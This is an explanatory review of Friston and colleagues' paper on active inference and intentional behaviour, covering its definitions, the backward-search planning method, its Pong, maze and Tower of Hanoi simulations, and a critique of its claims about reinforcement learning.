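# "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" by Friston, Parr and Colleagues

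## What do the authors mean by reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour?

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, by Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, is a theoretical neuroscience paper about when behaviour counts as purposeful. It distinguishes reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. The authors then compare simulated agents on a maze, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a simplified version of the video game Pong. The Pong simulation imitates an earlier experiment in which neurons growing in a dish controlled the paddle.

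Karl Friston, the first author, is a neuroscientist at University College London who developed much of the underlying theory. Seven of the other authors are affiliated with the company VERSES AI. Friston lists it as a second affiliation in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (2024), a review by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston that explains the theory in plainer terms. Brett Kagan, of the company Cortical Labs in Melbourne, led the experiment with the neurons, with Friston and Adeel Razi of Monash University as co-authors. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* is therefore partly the experimenters' interpretation of their own earlier result.

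The authors posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2023. *Neural Computation* published a revised version in 2025 (volume 37, issue 4, pages 666–700), according to the reading list under *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on the philosophy website Brains. In the revision, the authors reworded the abstract, mostly where it describes the neurons.

### The theory behind the definitions

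Active inference is a theory that perception, learning and action all serve to make an agent's observations fit its model of the world. This *generative model* is a set of probabilities that describes how hidden causes produce the agent's observations. The hidden causes are called *latent states*, because the agent has to infer them, and the observations are called *outcomes*. In Pong, the true position of the ball is part of the latent state and the pattern of lit pixels is the outcome. A generative model needs a prior (how probable each state is before any evidence) and a likelihood (which outcomes each state tends to produce). An agent that plans also needs transition probabilities, which describe how its actions change the state.

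An outcome that the model makes improbable is, in the technical sense, surprising. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a fish out of water: a fish that often found itself in that state would not be a fish for long, so living things must on the whole avoid surprise. Computing surprise exactly is usually too hard, because the agent would have to add up every possible cause of what it observed. Active inference uses a substitute, the *variational free energy*. Leaving out the terms for actions and for learning, it is

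F = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ] − ln P(o)

Here o is the outcome, s is the latent state, Q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state, and P(s | o) is the belief the agent would hold if it applied Bayes' rule exactly. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is never negative. So F is never less than the surprise, −ln P(o), and equals it when Q(s) matches P(s | o). An agent can lower F by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing what it will observe next, which is action.

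F has a limitation for anything that plans. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, point out that it is a function of observations, and nobody has yet observed the futures among which an agent must choose. For that purpose the theory has a forward-looking score, the *expected free energy*:

G(u) = D_KL[ Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c) ] − E[ ln Q(o | s, u) ]

The letter u stands for a policy, a course of action open to the agent. In this paper's simulations it is usually a single next move. The first term, *risk*, is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts if it does u, Q(o | u), and the outcomes it prefers, P(o | c). Active inference is peculiar in expressing preferences as probabilities, so an agent that prefers warmth expects, before any evidence, to be warm. The second term, including its minus sign, is *ambiguity*, or how unpredictable the outcome would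 remain, on average, even if the agent knew the latent state. The full equation also adds value to a move for what it would teach the agent about its own model. This added value vanishes once there is nothing left to learn.

An invented example illustrates risk and ambiguity. An agent stands between two rooms. The lamp in one room is always on, and the lamp in the other flickers, so the agent has a 50% chance of seeing it lit. The agent knows this, and its preferences give light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Moving to the steady room carries a risk of 0.105 (the natural logarithm of 1/0.9) and no ambiguity. Moving to the flickering room carries a risk of 0.511 and an ambiguity of 0.693, so its G is 1.204. Lower values are better, and the steady room has both lower risk and lower ambiguity.

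### Three kinds of behaviour

Reactive behaviour involves no anticipation of consequences. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" also classes model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. In these methods, an agent learns from reward which action to take without learning to predict what the action will bring about. The paper's example is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one number for every pairing of a situation and an action, and tends to choose the action with the highest number. The paper also counts deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, as reactive.

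The line between reactive and sentient behaviour depends on whether a system predicts which events will follow its actions. A thermostat is therefore reactive, even though it has a goal in the everyday sense, its set temperature. A Q-learning table is also reactive, because each number in it estimates the total reward that will follow an action but not which events will follow.

Sentient behaviour, in the paper's usage, is behaviour that an agent selects by predicting the sensory consequences of its options. The formula is

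P(u) = σ(−G)

where P(u) is the probability of choosing u and σ is the softmax function. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. For the two rooms, e to the power −0.105 is 0.9 and e to the power −1.204 is 0.3. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the agent goes to the steady room three times in four.

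Pezzulo and colleagues define sentient behaviour as the capacity to infer states of the world and act on them with a sense of purpose. They say that active inference meets this definition if and only if the generative model includes the consequences of action. The definition doesn't require the capacity to feel, which is what "sentient" usually means in ethics and philosophy of mind. They add that it has no "phenomenological commitments", meaning that it takes no position on whether any experience accompanies the behaviour. "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" also leaves that question open, although its wording is not always careful. In the abstract, agents "model the consequences of their actions", but in the conclusion they "are aware of" those consequences, and nothing in the equations supports the stronger verb. Parr and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper, later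 chose a more guarded phrase, "the appearance of purpose and, perhaps, sentience". Other neuroscientists had already objected to the word "sentient" when Kagan's team applied it to the neurons in the dish.

Intentional behaviour adds a goal, and the goal is a latent state. The agent starts out with a firm belief that it will end up in some particular state, its *intended state*, and it avoids moves that cannot lead there:

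P(u) = σ(−G − H)

H penalises moves into states that are not on a path to the goal. The agent finds these paths by working backwards from the goal to its current state. Suppose the agent intends to be outside, the only way out is through the flickering room, and the steady room is a dead end. If H adds 6.9 to the steady room's score, the odds of the agent choosing it over the flickering room fall by a factor of about a thousand. The agent now walks into the flickering room more than 99 times in 100, although its preference for light has not changed.

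"Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" calls an agent that uses G alone *abductive*, after abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It calls an agent that also has intended states *inductive*, after backward induction, which means working back from the end of a problem to solve it.

Friston and colleagues also suggest which living things might show which kind of behaviour. A thermostat is merely reactive, but insects might be sentient without being intentional, and mammals might be intentional. They are right to hedge, because the simulations involve neither insects nor mammals. Edward Tolman's work gives an independent reason to take the suggestion about mammals seriously. Tolman, a psychologist whose work Pezzulo and colleagues count among the roots of active inference, proposed in 1948 that rodents and humans find their way through mazes by learning a mental map, rather than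 by repeating whichever turns had brought the most reward. Such a map is the kind of latent-state model that intentional behaviour requires. But Tolman's proposal doesn't imply that rodents plan backwards from a goal, or that insects don't.

### Preferring an outcome and intending a state

The authors argue that the step from σ(−G) to σ(−G − H) introduces a different kind of behaviour, because preferences and intentions constrain an agent differently. Preferences over outcomes apply all along the route, so that an agent avoids darkness at every step, whereas an intended state constrains only where the route ends. Intending also requires a more precise model. An agent can prefer light with only a vague idea of where it is, but it needs precise beliefs about which states lead to which to rule out dead ends.

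A goal over latent states can sometimes distinguish between places that produce the same outcomes. If the building had two exits opening onto identical courtyards, such a goal could single out the left-hand courtyard, but a preference over outcomes could not, because the two courtyards look the same.

Where every latent state produces its own distinctive outcome, however, a modeller can translate a goal defined over outcomes into one defined over latent states, and vice versa. The two agents then differ mainly in how far ahead they look. The abductive agents in the paper score only their next move, while H carries information back from a goal that may be dozens of moves away. If the agent between the two rooms had a strong enough preference for daylight and evaluated two moves instead of one, it would pass through the flickering room without H. Friston and colleagues come close to conceding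 this when they remark that an agent whose preferences concern only the final state needs deep planning to show intentional behaviour, which implies that preferences and sufficient planning depth can produce it.

Other work in active inference draws the line elsewhere. *Flexible intentions*, which models goal-directed movement, treats intentions as representations of future states that act as priors over the agent's current belief. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* describes priors over hidden states as "preferences or goals", whereas Friston's group keeps the word "preferences" for outcomes. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recent result that one can recast minimising expected free energy as minimising ordinary variational free energy by adding suitable priors to the generative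 model. If so, the same consideration can appear as part of the score or as part of the model.

So the difference seems to be planning depth, plus the ability to specify goals that look alike from outside. This distinction is useful for someone building an agent, but it is weaker than the words "sentient" and "intentional" suggest, since in ordinary speech an intention is more than a desire with a longer horizon.

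Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the interview at Brains, objects that Friston's framework presupposes preferences and goals and never explains how a system comes to have them. The objection has some force here because modellers usually enter the intended state by hand, as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the goal, although "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" notes that an agent can also learn it. By the formula, an agent whose programmer typed in the goal behaves just as intentionally as one that arrived at the goal unaided. The paper claims that the simulated behaviour could be described as intentional to the extent that one can describe beliefs about the ultimate consequences of plans as intentions.

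### What the definitions imply for AI

The 2023 text of "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" says that a baby, or an "unexplainable neural network", could not, "by definition", act intentionally, because it lacks either a precise generative model of latent states or a mechanism for specifying intended states.

In that sentence, Friston, Parr and colleagues stipulate that intentional behaviour requires a precise model and a specified goal, which they are free to do. They also claim that babies and opaque neural networks lack such a model, but this is a factual claim that the paper doesn't test. The word "unexplainable" adds to the problem because it describes what observers can work out about a network rather than what the network contains. A network might have learned a detailed model of latent states in a form that nobody has yet deciphered.

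Opaque networks of this sort do carry out long tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that by 2026, according to measurements by the evaluation group METR, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a person more than ten hours about half the time. It rightly cautions that these measurements cover software tasks with checkable specifications and do not establish reliable autonomy in general. They also do not show that the models hold intended states in the paper's sense, since a system might complete a long task by some method other than backward elimination. But if these systems do fail the paper's definition, that does not prevent them from doing sustained work towards a distant end, so anyone who read "cannot act intentionally" as a forecast of what neural networks would be unable to do would have been misled.

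The same goes for a related contrast that Pezzulo and colleagues drew in January 2024, between active inference agents, which learn by acting, and generative AI systems, most of which learned "passively from large predefined datasets". *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes how developers now also train software agents on thousands of real tasks, in simulated environments that they can copy, reset and replay. These agents do learn from the results of their actions.

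Roman Leventov, who shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, wrote that the labels could annoy many people, because all reinforcement learning, even in very advanced forms, counts as "reactive", while fairly primitive active inference agents count as "sentient". Leventov advised readers to ignore the three labels and look at the concrete properties of each framework. That seems right, and little is lost by doing so, because every result in the paper can be restated as a comparison between agents that use G and agents that use G and H.

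Leventov's other observation is about safety. The paper presents goals in latent states as a fast and efficient way to plan, which Leventov notes is a gain in capability and not a safety property, though safety was not the paper's purpose. Leventov is sympathetic to the hope that an AI system with an explicit goal, held in a known place in its model, would be easier to inspect and correct than one whose aims are spread across millions of learned parameters. The paper doesn't argue for this, but Leventov names other work that does, including a 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues and a proposal from the same year by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and judges those arguments incomplete. The difficulty is that if a model had learned its own latent states from raw data, someone would first have to work out what the state marked as the goal stood for. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's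 simulations, where the goal singles out one of 360 arrangements of coloured balls, because the modellers know what each state means.

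## How does inductive planning work?

The penalty H comes from a search that starts at the goal and works backwards. Friston and colleagues begin with the idea that an agent that is unsure which state will come next can still rule out some states with certainty.

### From the goal back to the present

The search uses the agent's transition probabilities, its intended state and its belief about its current state. It runs as follows:

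1. Mark the intended state as *eligible*, and every other state as ineligible.
2. Turn the transition probabilities into a yes/no table. A pair of states gets a "yes" if some action leads from one to the other with a probability above a small threshold, ε.
3. Step backwards, adding every state from which the agent can reach an eligible state in one move. States that are already eligible stay eligible.
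4. Repeat step 3 until the current state becomes eligible. The number of backward steps is the length of the shortest route to the goal.
5. Go back to the eligible set as it stood one step earlier, and attach a high cost to every state outside it. H for a move is this cost multiplied by the probability that the move leads to such a state.
6. Add H to G, choose a move, and run the search again from the new state.

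Friston and colleagues calculate the penalty from the logarithm of "a small value". pymdp, an open-source Python package for simulating active inference agents, uses 0.001 by default, and −ln(0.001) is about 6.9.

Take an agent at A that can move to B or to a dead end, X. B leads to C, and C leads to the goal. The eligible set grows like this:

| Backward steps | Eligible states |
|---|---|
| 0 | goal |
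| 1 | goal, C |
| 2 | goal, C, B |
| 3 | goal, C, B, A |

A becomes eligible after three steps, so the goal is three moves away. One step earlier, the set contained the goal, C and B. Of these, the agent can reach only B in one move from A, so B must be its next state.

Now suppose that X looks better in the short run, with a G of 1 against 2 for B. Without H, the agent picks X with probability 0.73. Adding the penalty of 6.9 to X's score raises the probability of B to about 0.997. An agent that takes the most probable move will always go to B, but one that samples from the probabilities will still enter the dead end about once in 370 choices. If G were lower for X by more than 6.9, the agent would prefer the dead end despite its intention. Friston and colleagues write that the method in principle guarantees a path to any intended state that the agent can reach, but this holds only if the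 penalty is large compared with the differences in G.

Friston, Parr and colleagues describe the excluded states as dead ends, but the search also excludes detours. Suppose A also led to a state D, and D led to B. The agent could reach the goal through D, but D is three moves from the goal, no closer than A. D is therefore not in the two-step set and gets the same penalty as X.

Preferences and curiosity (the value of information in G) therefore affect only the choice among moves that begin equally short routes. In a demonstration included with pymdp, an agent crosses an open seven-by-seven grid from the centre to a corner, which it can do in six moves by 20 different routes. If one of these were better lit or less familiar, G could make the agent favour it. But the demonstration switches curiosity off, and another pymdp notebook omits it on the grounds that the model is deterministic.

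Strong preferences can also take effect earlier. In Friston and colleagues' program, the yes/no table leaves out transitions into states to which the agent is sufficiently averse, so the search only considers routes that avoid them. The program also accepts several intended states at once and plans towards whichever is the fewest moves away.

### Why it is cheap, and what is new

An agent that plans forwards has to compare sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. *On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent with eight actions that looks 15 moves ahead, which would have to compare about 35 trillion sequences.

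The backward search keeps a single list of eligible states and updates it at each step, rather than listing sequences of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi simulation, which has 360 states, Friston and colleagues report searching 64 moves deep within milliseconds. Checking every cell of a 360-by-360 table 64 times takes about 8 million yes/no operations, and a program can skip the cells that contain a "no", which is most of them. With five options at each of 64 moves, a forward search would have to check about 5 × 10^44 sequences.

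Working backwards is much older than active inference. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, built it on the principle that every remaining part of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Backward induction applies this principle from the end of a problem. As *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) explains, it finds the best last action, uses the result to find the best action before that, and continues until there is a best action for every state at every point in time. In symbols,

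V_n(s) = max_u [ r(s, u) + Σ P(s′ | s, u) V_{n−1}(s′) ]

Here V_n(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s with n moves left, r is the immediate reward, and the sum averages over the states s′ that action u might lead to. Inductive planning replaces V_n(s) with a binary value that records whether the agent can still reach the goal from s in n moves. The resulting procedure is a breadth-first search run backward from the goal.

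Nor were Friston and colleagues the first to plan backwards in active inference. Paul and colleagues had posted their method five months earlier, and two of them, Aswin Paul and Adeel Razi, are also authors of the later paper. Their algorithm scores the last move by how far its predicted outcomes lie from the preferred ones. It then scores each earlier move by its own expected free energy plus the expected score of the move after it, so the probabilities stay in the calculation throughout. For an agent with 100 states and eight actions that plans 15 moves ahead, they estimate that a full forward search through possible actions and their results would take about 3.5 × 10^43 calculations. Their formula for the backward method gives 12,000. (The formula leaves out the work of averaging over possible next states, which could multiply the figure by up to 100.)

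Most of the saving in computation therefore comes from working backwards, which Paul and colleagues already did. The yes/no table makes each step simpler but discards the probabilities. Friston and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work but say that their method is "not vanilla backwards induction", and it does differ in two ways. The search produces a penalty instead of a decision, so expected free energy still influences each move. The goal is also a latent state, whereas Paul and colleagues define it as a preferred outcome.

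### What the agent has to know

The method requires an agent to know which states lead to which, have a precisely specified goal and be confident about its current state. Friston and colleagues defend the first two requirements. They argue that goals are precise by stipulation, since nobody can form an intention without specifying the intended result to some degree. They also argue that an agent that minimises expected free energy as it learns will end up with precise beliefs about transitions between states, because this kind of learning maximises the information that each state carries about the next.

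The argument about goals is reasonable, but the algorithm needs a list of states, which is a stronger requirement than "to some degree". Someone can intend to find a better job without being able to list the states that would count as one. Allowing several intended states helps only if the agent or its programmer can specify them.

The argument about learning has a clearer limit, because learning can remove an agent's ignorance about the world but not the world's randomness. An agent that studies a fair coin for long enough will become certain that the chance of heads is one half, but it still won't be able to predict the next toss. The yes/no table cannot record this probability, so the result can depend heavily on the threshold.

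Suppose that the agent at A can take a rickety bridge or a longer road. The bridge is one move away, and trying to cross it leads to the goal with probability 0.15. Otherwise the agent falls into a river it can't leave. The road takes three moves and is safe. With a threshold of 0.1, the table includes the bridge as a way to the goal. The search therefore finds a two-move route, penalises the first step along the road as a detour, and sends the agent to the bridge, where it fails 85% of the time. With a threshold of 0.2, the table excludes the bridge and the agent takes the road. G would not correct the mistake made at 0.1, because it is computed only one move ahead and the fall comes on the second move. Planning that keeps the probabilities, like that of Paul and colleagues, would favour the road without any threshold. The two pymdp notebooks set the threshold at 0.1 and 0.5, which would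 lead to different choices here.

Paul and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 25% noise in both the agent's movements and its observations. The method did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its environment, and better when the goal moved every ten episodes. So backward planning can work despite noise. Noise also does less harm to inductive planning when mistakes are reversible, because the agent repeats the search after every move, starting from wherever it has landed.

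Uncertainty about the current state causes a different problem. The search stops when the probability that the agent is in an eligible state reaches its maximum. Suppose the agent believes with 60% confidence that it is three moves from the goal, and with 40% confidence that it is in a similar-looking place seven moves away. The probability reaches 0.6 after three backward steps and 1 only after seven. If the program follows the rule literally, it will penalise states more than six moves from the goal. No single move from the nearer place leads that far away, so H guides the agent only according to the farther place, which the agent considers less likely.

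Very large worlds are a problem for inductive planning even when nothing in them is random. The simulated puzzle has only four balls on three towers, which can be arranged in 360 ways. Ten balls, on towers tall enough to hold them all, could be arranged in about 240 million ways, and a full table of transitions would have more than 10^16 cells. A program could store only the "yes" entries, but it would still have to work through a vast number of states. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) make the general point that "flat" models, which describe everything at a single level of detail, soon have too many states, transitions and policies to use directly. Planning in milliseconds with 360 states is therefore only weak evidence that the method would be fast in worlds of realistic size.

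### Later uses of the method

The main attempt to get round the problem of size is to plan over events instead of moments. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) built a model that groups neighbouring pixels and successive frames into larger units, level by level. They trained it on a version of Pong with a screen of 108 blocks. From 21,280 frames of random play, they kept 1,024, in sequences that led from one hit to the next without a miss. The model compressed these into 233 events of four time steps each. A backward search over these events showed that the agent could reach a hit from nearly all of them within 16 events.

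The researchers then added some randomness to the agent's movements. The agent never missed the ball in Pong, but it occasionally did in a simplified Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out rows of targets with a ball. After a miss, it could not resume skilled play until a situation it recognised came up. This is because the trained model contains only transitions from successful play, so the backward search has no transitions to follow from other situations. *From pixels to planning* repeats the condition that beliefs about transitions must be precise. By design, it reports no benchmark scores, so it does not show how the approach compares with other ways of learning these games.

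pymdp has made the method available to other researchers. Heins, in *Announcement*, a message introducing version 1.0.0 of the package, recommends it particularly for problems with a long horizon and deterministic or nearly deterministic transitions. That is a fair description of where it should work. The user also has to choose how many steps back the search may go. The grid demonstration allows seven for the six-move trip from the centre, then raises the limit to 14 when the agent starts in the opposite corner, 12 moves from its goal. With the lower limit, the search would have ended before it reached the agent.

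*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified version of inductive planning to model how rodents learn a maze task. The animal has to visit four reward sites in the same order throughout, although the sites move between blocks of trials. The model's upper level learns the order and selects the next site, which becomes the intended state of a lower level that navigates among 105 locations. The agent therefore picks its own intermediate goals instead of needing each one entered by hand.

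Van de Maele and colleagues also made the penalty for a location proportional to its distance from the goal, whereas the 2023 method only separates eligible states from ineligible ones. A graded penalty should work better when the agent is unsure where it is, because the agent can average the distance over all the places it might be.

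## What did the simulated agents do, and do they rule out reinforcement learning?

Friston and colleagues simulated three tasks. In Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, they compared an abductive agent, which uses expected free energy alone, with an inductive agent, which also has an intended state. In the third task, a maze, they tested only an inductive agent.

### Pong

The simulated board is five squares wide and six high. A ball crosses it diagonally, one square per time step, and bounces off the edges. The paddle is one square wide and moves along the lower edge by at most one square per step. The agent observes 30 pixels, one for each square, each either on or off. Whenever the paddle misses the ball, the program feeds random input to all 30 pixels.

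The agent's model contains 40 latent states for the game, arranged in a loop so that each state leads to the next. A separate part of the model has three options, which move the paddle left, move it right or leave it where it is. The agent has to learn what these options do and which pixels go with which state. It learns by counting how often each pixel is on in each state.

The loop gives the agent a considerable head start, although Friston and colleagues call this model "naïve". If the ball turns round in the edge squares, it takes eight steps to cross the board sideways and return, and ten to do so vertically. Its path therefore repeats every 40 steps, the same length as the loop. The agent starts with the game's period built in and has to learn what each moment looks like.

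The simulation lasted 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. The abductive agent missed every ball until about step 150, then began to produce short rallies of up to seven hits. On a harder board, eight squares wide and four high, it took about twice as long to learn and never managed more than four hits in a row. These results come from one run on each board, so they don't show how much performance varies between runs. Still, the rally of seven is unlikely to be luck, because a paddle that picked one of five columns at random would hit seven balls in a row about once in 78,000 attempts.

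The difference between the boards makes sense because the agent looks only one step ahead. On the easier board, the ball lands every ten steps, never more than two columns from where it last landed. On the harder board, it lands every six steps and sometimes six columns away, so the paddle sometimes has to start moving immediately and not stop. Each circuit of the harder board includes one run of four landings no more than two columns apart, which may be why the longest rally there was four.

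### Why the agent seems to want to hit the ball

The abductive agent hits the ball without having been given that goal. Friston and colleagues explain that it does so because it avoids ambiguous states. When the paddle meets the ball, the screen looks the same each time, so the agent learns to associate that state with a definite pattern of pixels. After a miss the screen is random, so the agent learns that this state could look like anything. This ambiguity raises the state's expected free energy, so the agent avoids moves that lead to it, which it can only do by getting the paddle under the ball. To an observer, the agent seems to be trying to keep a rally going.

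This explanation is incomplete, because expected free energy also includes risk. Suppose the agent has no preference among the possible screens and nothing left to learn about its model. Risk then measures how far the predicted screens are from complete randomness, so it is highest for the orderly screens that follow a hit. The scores are as follows, where 20.8 is 30 times the natural logarithm of 2:

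| What the agent expects | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit, then one known screen | 20.8 | 0 | 20.8 |
| A hit, then one of two equally likely screens, depending on the latent state | 20.1 | 0 | 20.1 |
| A miss, then a random screen | 0 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

If the agent knows exactly which state comes next, a hit and a miss score the same. A hit scores better only when the agent is unsure of its latent state, because it can use an orderly screen to work out where the ball is. This fits the more general observation in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) that active inference favours observations that are both informative and predictable.

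Friston and colleagues mention no preferences among screens in this simulation, and the loop leaves the agent little to be unsure about. Either some uncertainty about the state remained, or something else in the program made hits score better than misses. Their graphs show how confident the agent was about its moves but not about its state, so they don't show which explanation is right.

### What the intended state adds in Pong

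Friston and colleagues marked the states in which the paddle hits the ball as the inductive agent's intended states. They compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. On the harder board, this agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently by about three minutes.

The inductive agent is given hits as its goal and can plan further ahead than the abductive agent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. A useful control would have been an agent that prefers seeing a hit and plans six moves ahead, far enough to reach the next landing on the harder board. With three options per move, it would have to compare only 729 sequences.

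Friston and colleagues also say that the harder game requires the agent to anticipate distant outcomes. That is true of their agents, but a much simpler strategy would also work. The ball and the paddle both move one column per step, so once the paddle is under the ball, it can stay there by copying the ball's sideways movement. They mention this strategy and point out that their agents don't use it. Since it would keep a rally going indefinitely, fluent play is not in itself evidence of planning.

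### The maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The maze has 100 squares, and the agent can observe only whether its current square is white or black. It expects to be on white squares, so black ones are surprising, and Friston and colleagues compare them to a foot shock. The agent knows how its five options (four directions and staying put) change its location, but at first it doesn't know the colour of any square. It explored for 256 steps and visited every square before returning to any, because unvisited squares offered the most to learn.

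The agent then had a target to reach. With a weak preference for white squares, which made white about 2.7 times as probable as black, it took a shortcut across a black square. With a stronger preference, about 55 to 1, it took a route of about 20 steps that used only white squares. The routes differ because the program leaves black squares out of the backward search when the preference against them is strong.

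The agent learned the layout before it had a target and could use that knowledge as soon as it was given one. A Q-learning agent can't do this, because the numbers in its table estimate the reward for one particular task, and it has to revise them through further experience if the target moves. This is the clearest practical contrast with model-free reinforcement learning in the paper, but it follows from how the methods work. "Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour" doesn't include a simulation of a Q-learning agent.

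In the Tower of Hanoi task, an agent has to rearrange four coloured balls on three towers to match a target. Friston and colleagues gave an abductive agent and an inductive agent the same 100 problems, allowing 12 moves for each. Both agents already knew what each of the 360 arrangements looked like and which moves led from one to another. The abductive agent solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. The inductive agent solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

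The abductive agent was guided by how closely each arrangement resembled the target, which can be misleading. If a correctly placed ball sits on top of a misplaced one, the agent has to move the top ball to reach the one below, and this makes the arrangement less like the target. An agent that looks only one move ahead sees that loss but not the later gain.

Both agents look only one step ahead when computing G, as Friston and colleagues emphasise, but the inductive agent also searches backward over up to 64 moves. The experiment therefore compared, in effect, shallow planning with deep planning on a puzzle that requires planning. The inductive agent's perfect score was also predictable, because with a large enough penalty the search always leads to a shortest solution.

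The puzzle also doesn't show any benefit from defining the goal as a latent state, because every arrangement looks different. Letting the abductive agent plan eight moves ahead could have tested whether the type of goal matters. With five options per move, it would have to compare about 390,000 sequences, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The earlier backward method by Paul and colleagues, which defines goals as outcomes, would need far less computation.

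### The case against reinforcement learning

In the 2023 version, Friston and colleagues say they show that "neither sentient nor intentional behaviour can be explained by reinforcement learning". They didn't run a reinforcement learning agent on any of the three tasks, so the claim depends on their arguments.

The simulated agents learned to play Pong without any reward, but this doesn't show that reward would fail to produce the same behaviour. If a Q-learning agent received one point per hit and could identify the 40 positions in the ball's path, it would need a table of only 600 numbers for the easier board (40 positions × five paddle columns × three moves). With enough practice, it should learn to play well.

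Friston and colleagues could reply that a Q-learning agent would not predict the consequences of its moves, so its play would not count as sentient however good it was. That is correct by their definition, but then the definition alone excludes Q-learning. The simulations add nothing to the argument, because two agents could make exactly the same moves, one by looking them up in a table and the other by predicting what would happen.

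Friston and colleagues also argue that nobody can reward the neurons in the dish, because nobody knows what they find rewarding. Their theory does imply, however, that the neurons find unpredictability aversive. Kagan's team had made the same argument in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reasoning that if neurons act to reduce surprise, unpredictable stimulation after a mistake should make them less likely to repeat it.

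Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "punishment", or "negative reward", for an outcome that a system learns to avoid. Some already use surprise as a punishment. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that receive no external reward and learn by minimising or maximising their own surprise. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, a review of methods for studying cultured neurons, likens stimulation that depends on a culture's performance to reinforcement learning, and gives Pong as an example.

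Active inference gave the experimenters a reason to expect, before the experiment, that neurons would avoid unpredictable stimulation. Reinforcement learning explains how a system learns from rewards and punishments but doesn't predict which stimuli will act as punishments for a culture of neurons. This counts in favour of active inference as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the neurons learned without reinforcement.

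### Model-based methods and goals as rewards

The claim also overlooks much of reinforcement learning. The paper's "reactive" category covers model-free methods, but model-based agents learn how their environment responds to their actions and use this to choose what to do. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that such agents simulate possible futures. One of the two works they cite to show that reinforcement learning had already mastered Atari games is titled *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Some model-based methods predict only rewards or an internal summary of the state, but those that predict what the agent will observe seem to meet the paper's definition of sentient behaviour.

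Friston and Parr had already helped to work out how the two frameworks are related. They are among the authors of *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, which classes all active inference agents as model-based and gives a formula for turning rewards into preferences:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

C(s) is how strongly the agent prefers to be in state s, expressed as a probability, R(s) is the reward for being there, and the sum runs over all states. β controls how much the reward matters. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, suppose the target has a reward of 1 and the other 359 arrangements have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the target gets a preference of 0.0075, but with β = 10 it gets 0.98. Taking logarithms turns the preferences back into rewards, apart from a constant.

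As β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, provided that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers its state exactly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* also proves that the standard way of choosing actions in active inference maximises reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A recursive version, in which the agent assumes that it will also choose well later, maximises reward over any fixed number of steps. In this limit, the recursive version is the same as backward induction.

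An intended state can be turned into a reward even more directly. Suppose an agent loses one point for every move it makes before reaching the goal. If moves have predictable results, its best possible total from any state is minus the smallest number of moves to the goal, so it will always move to a state one step closer. H makes the inductive agent do the same, as long as the penalty is large enough. The two agents could differ only in how they choose between equally short routes.

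Curiosity is harder to translate into reward, because the value of information depends on what the agent believes, while an ordinary reward function depends only on the state of the world. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which Friston and Parr also co-wrote, therefore treats the expected utility that reinforcement learning maximises as a special case of expected free energy, without the terms for the value of information.

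But reinforcement learning can also treat an agent's beliefs as part of its state. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) takes this approach and finds that expected free energy approximates the policy of a Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent gathers information to obtain more reward later, so it needs no separate term for curiosity.

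These translations undermine the claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain the behaviour in these simulations, but they don't show that it is the better explanation. If a researcher can choose any reward function after seeing how an agent behaves, reinforcement learning can describe almost any behaviour, so the description explains very little. Active inference has the same problem when a researcher chooses the preferences afterwards.

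### Does it matter that the goal is a latent state?

Friston and colleagues reply, in effect, that an intended state is not a reward. They say that reinforcement learning defines goals through a reward function, while earlier active inference agents received rewards as a special kind of observation. *Scaling active inference* (2019) instead says that the theory itself doesn't single out any observation as a reward, but gives every observation a prior probability. In the new method, the goal is a latent state. Friston and colleagues argue that this produces a different kind of behaviour, because the agent can rule out countless paths before considering them.

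Reinforcement learning can attach rewards to states as well as observations. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* uses the standard definition of a decision problem, which attaches them to states. The agent rules out paths by searching backwards, and a planner that maximises reward can do that too.

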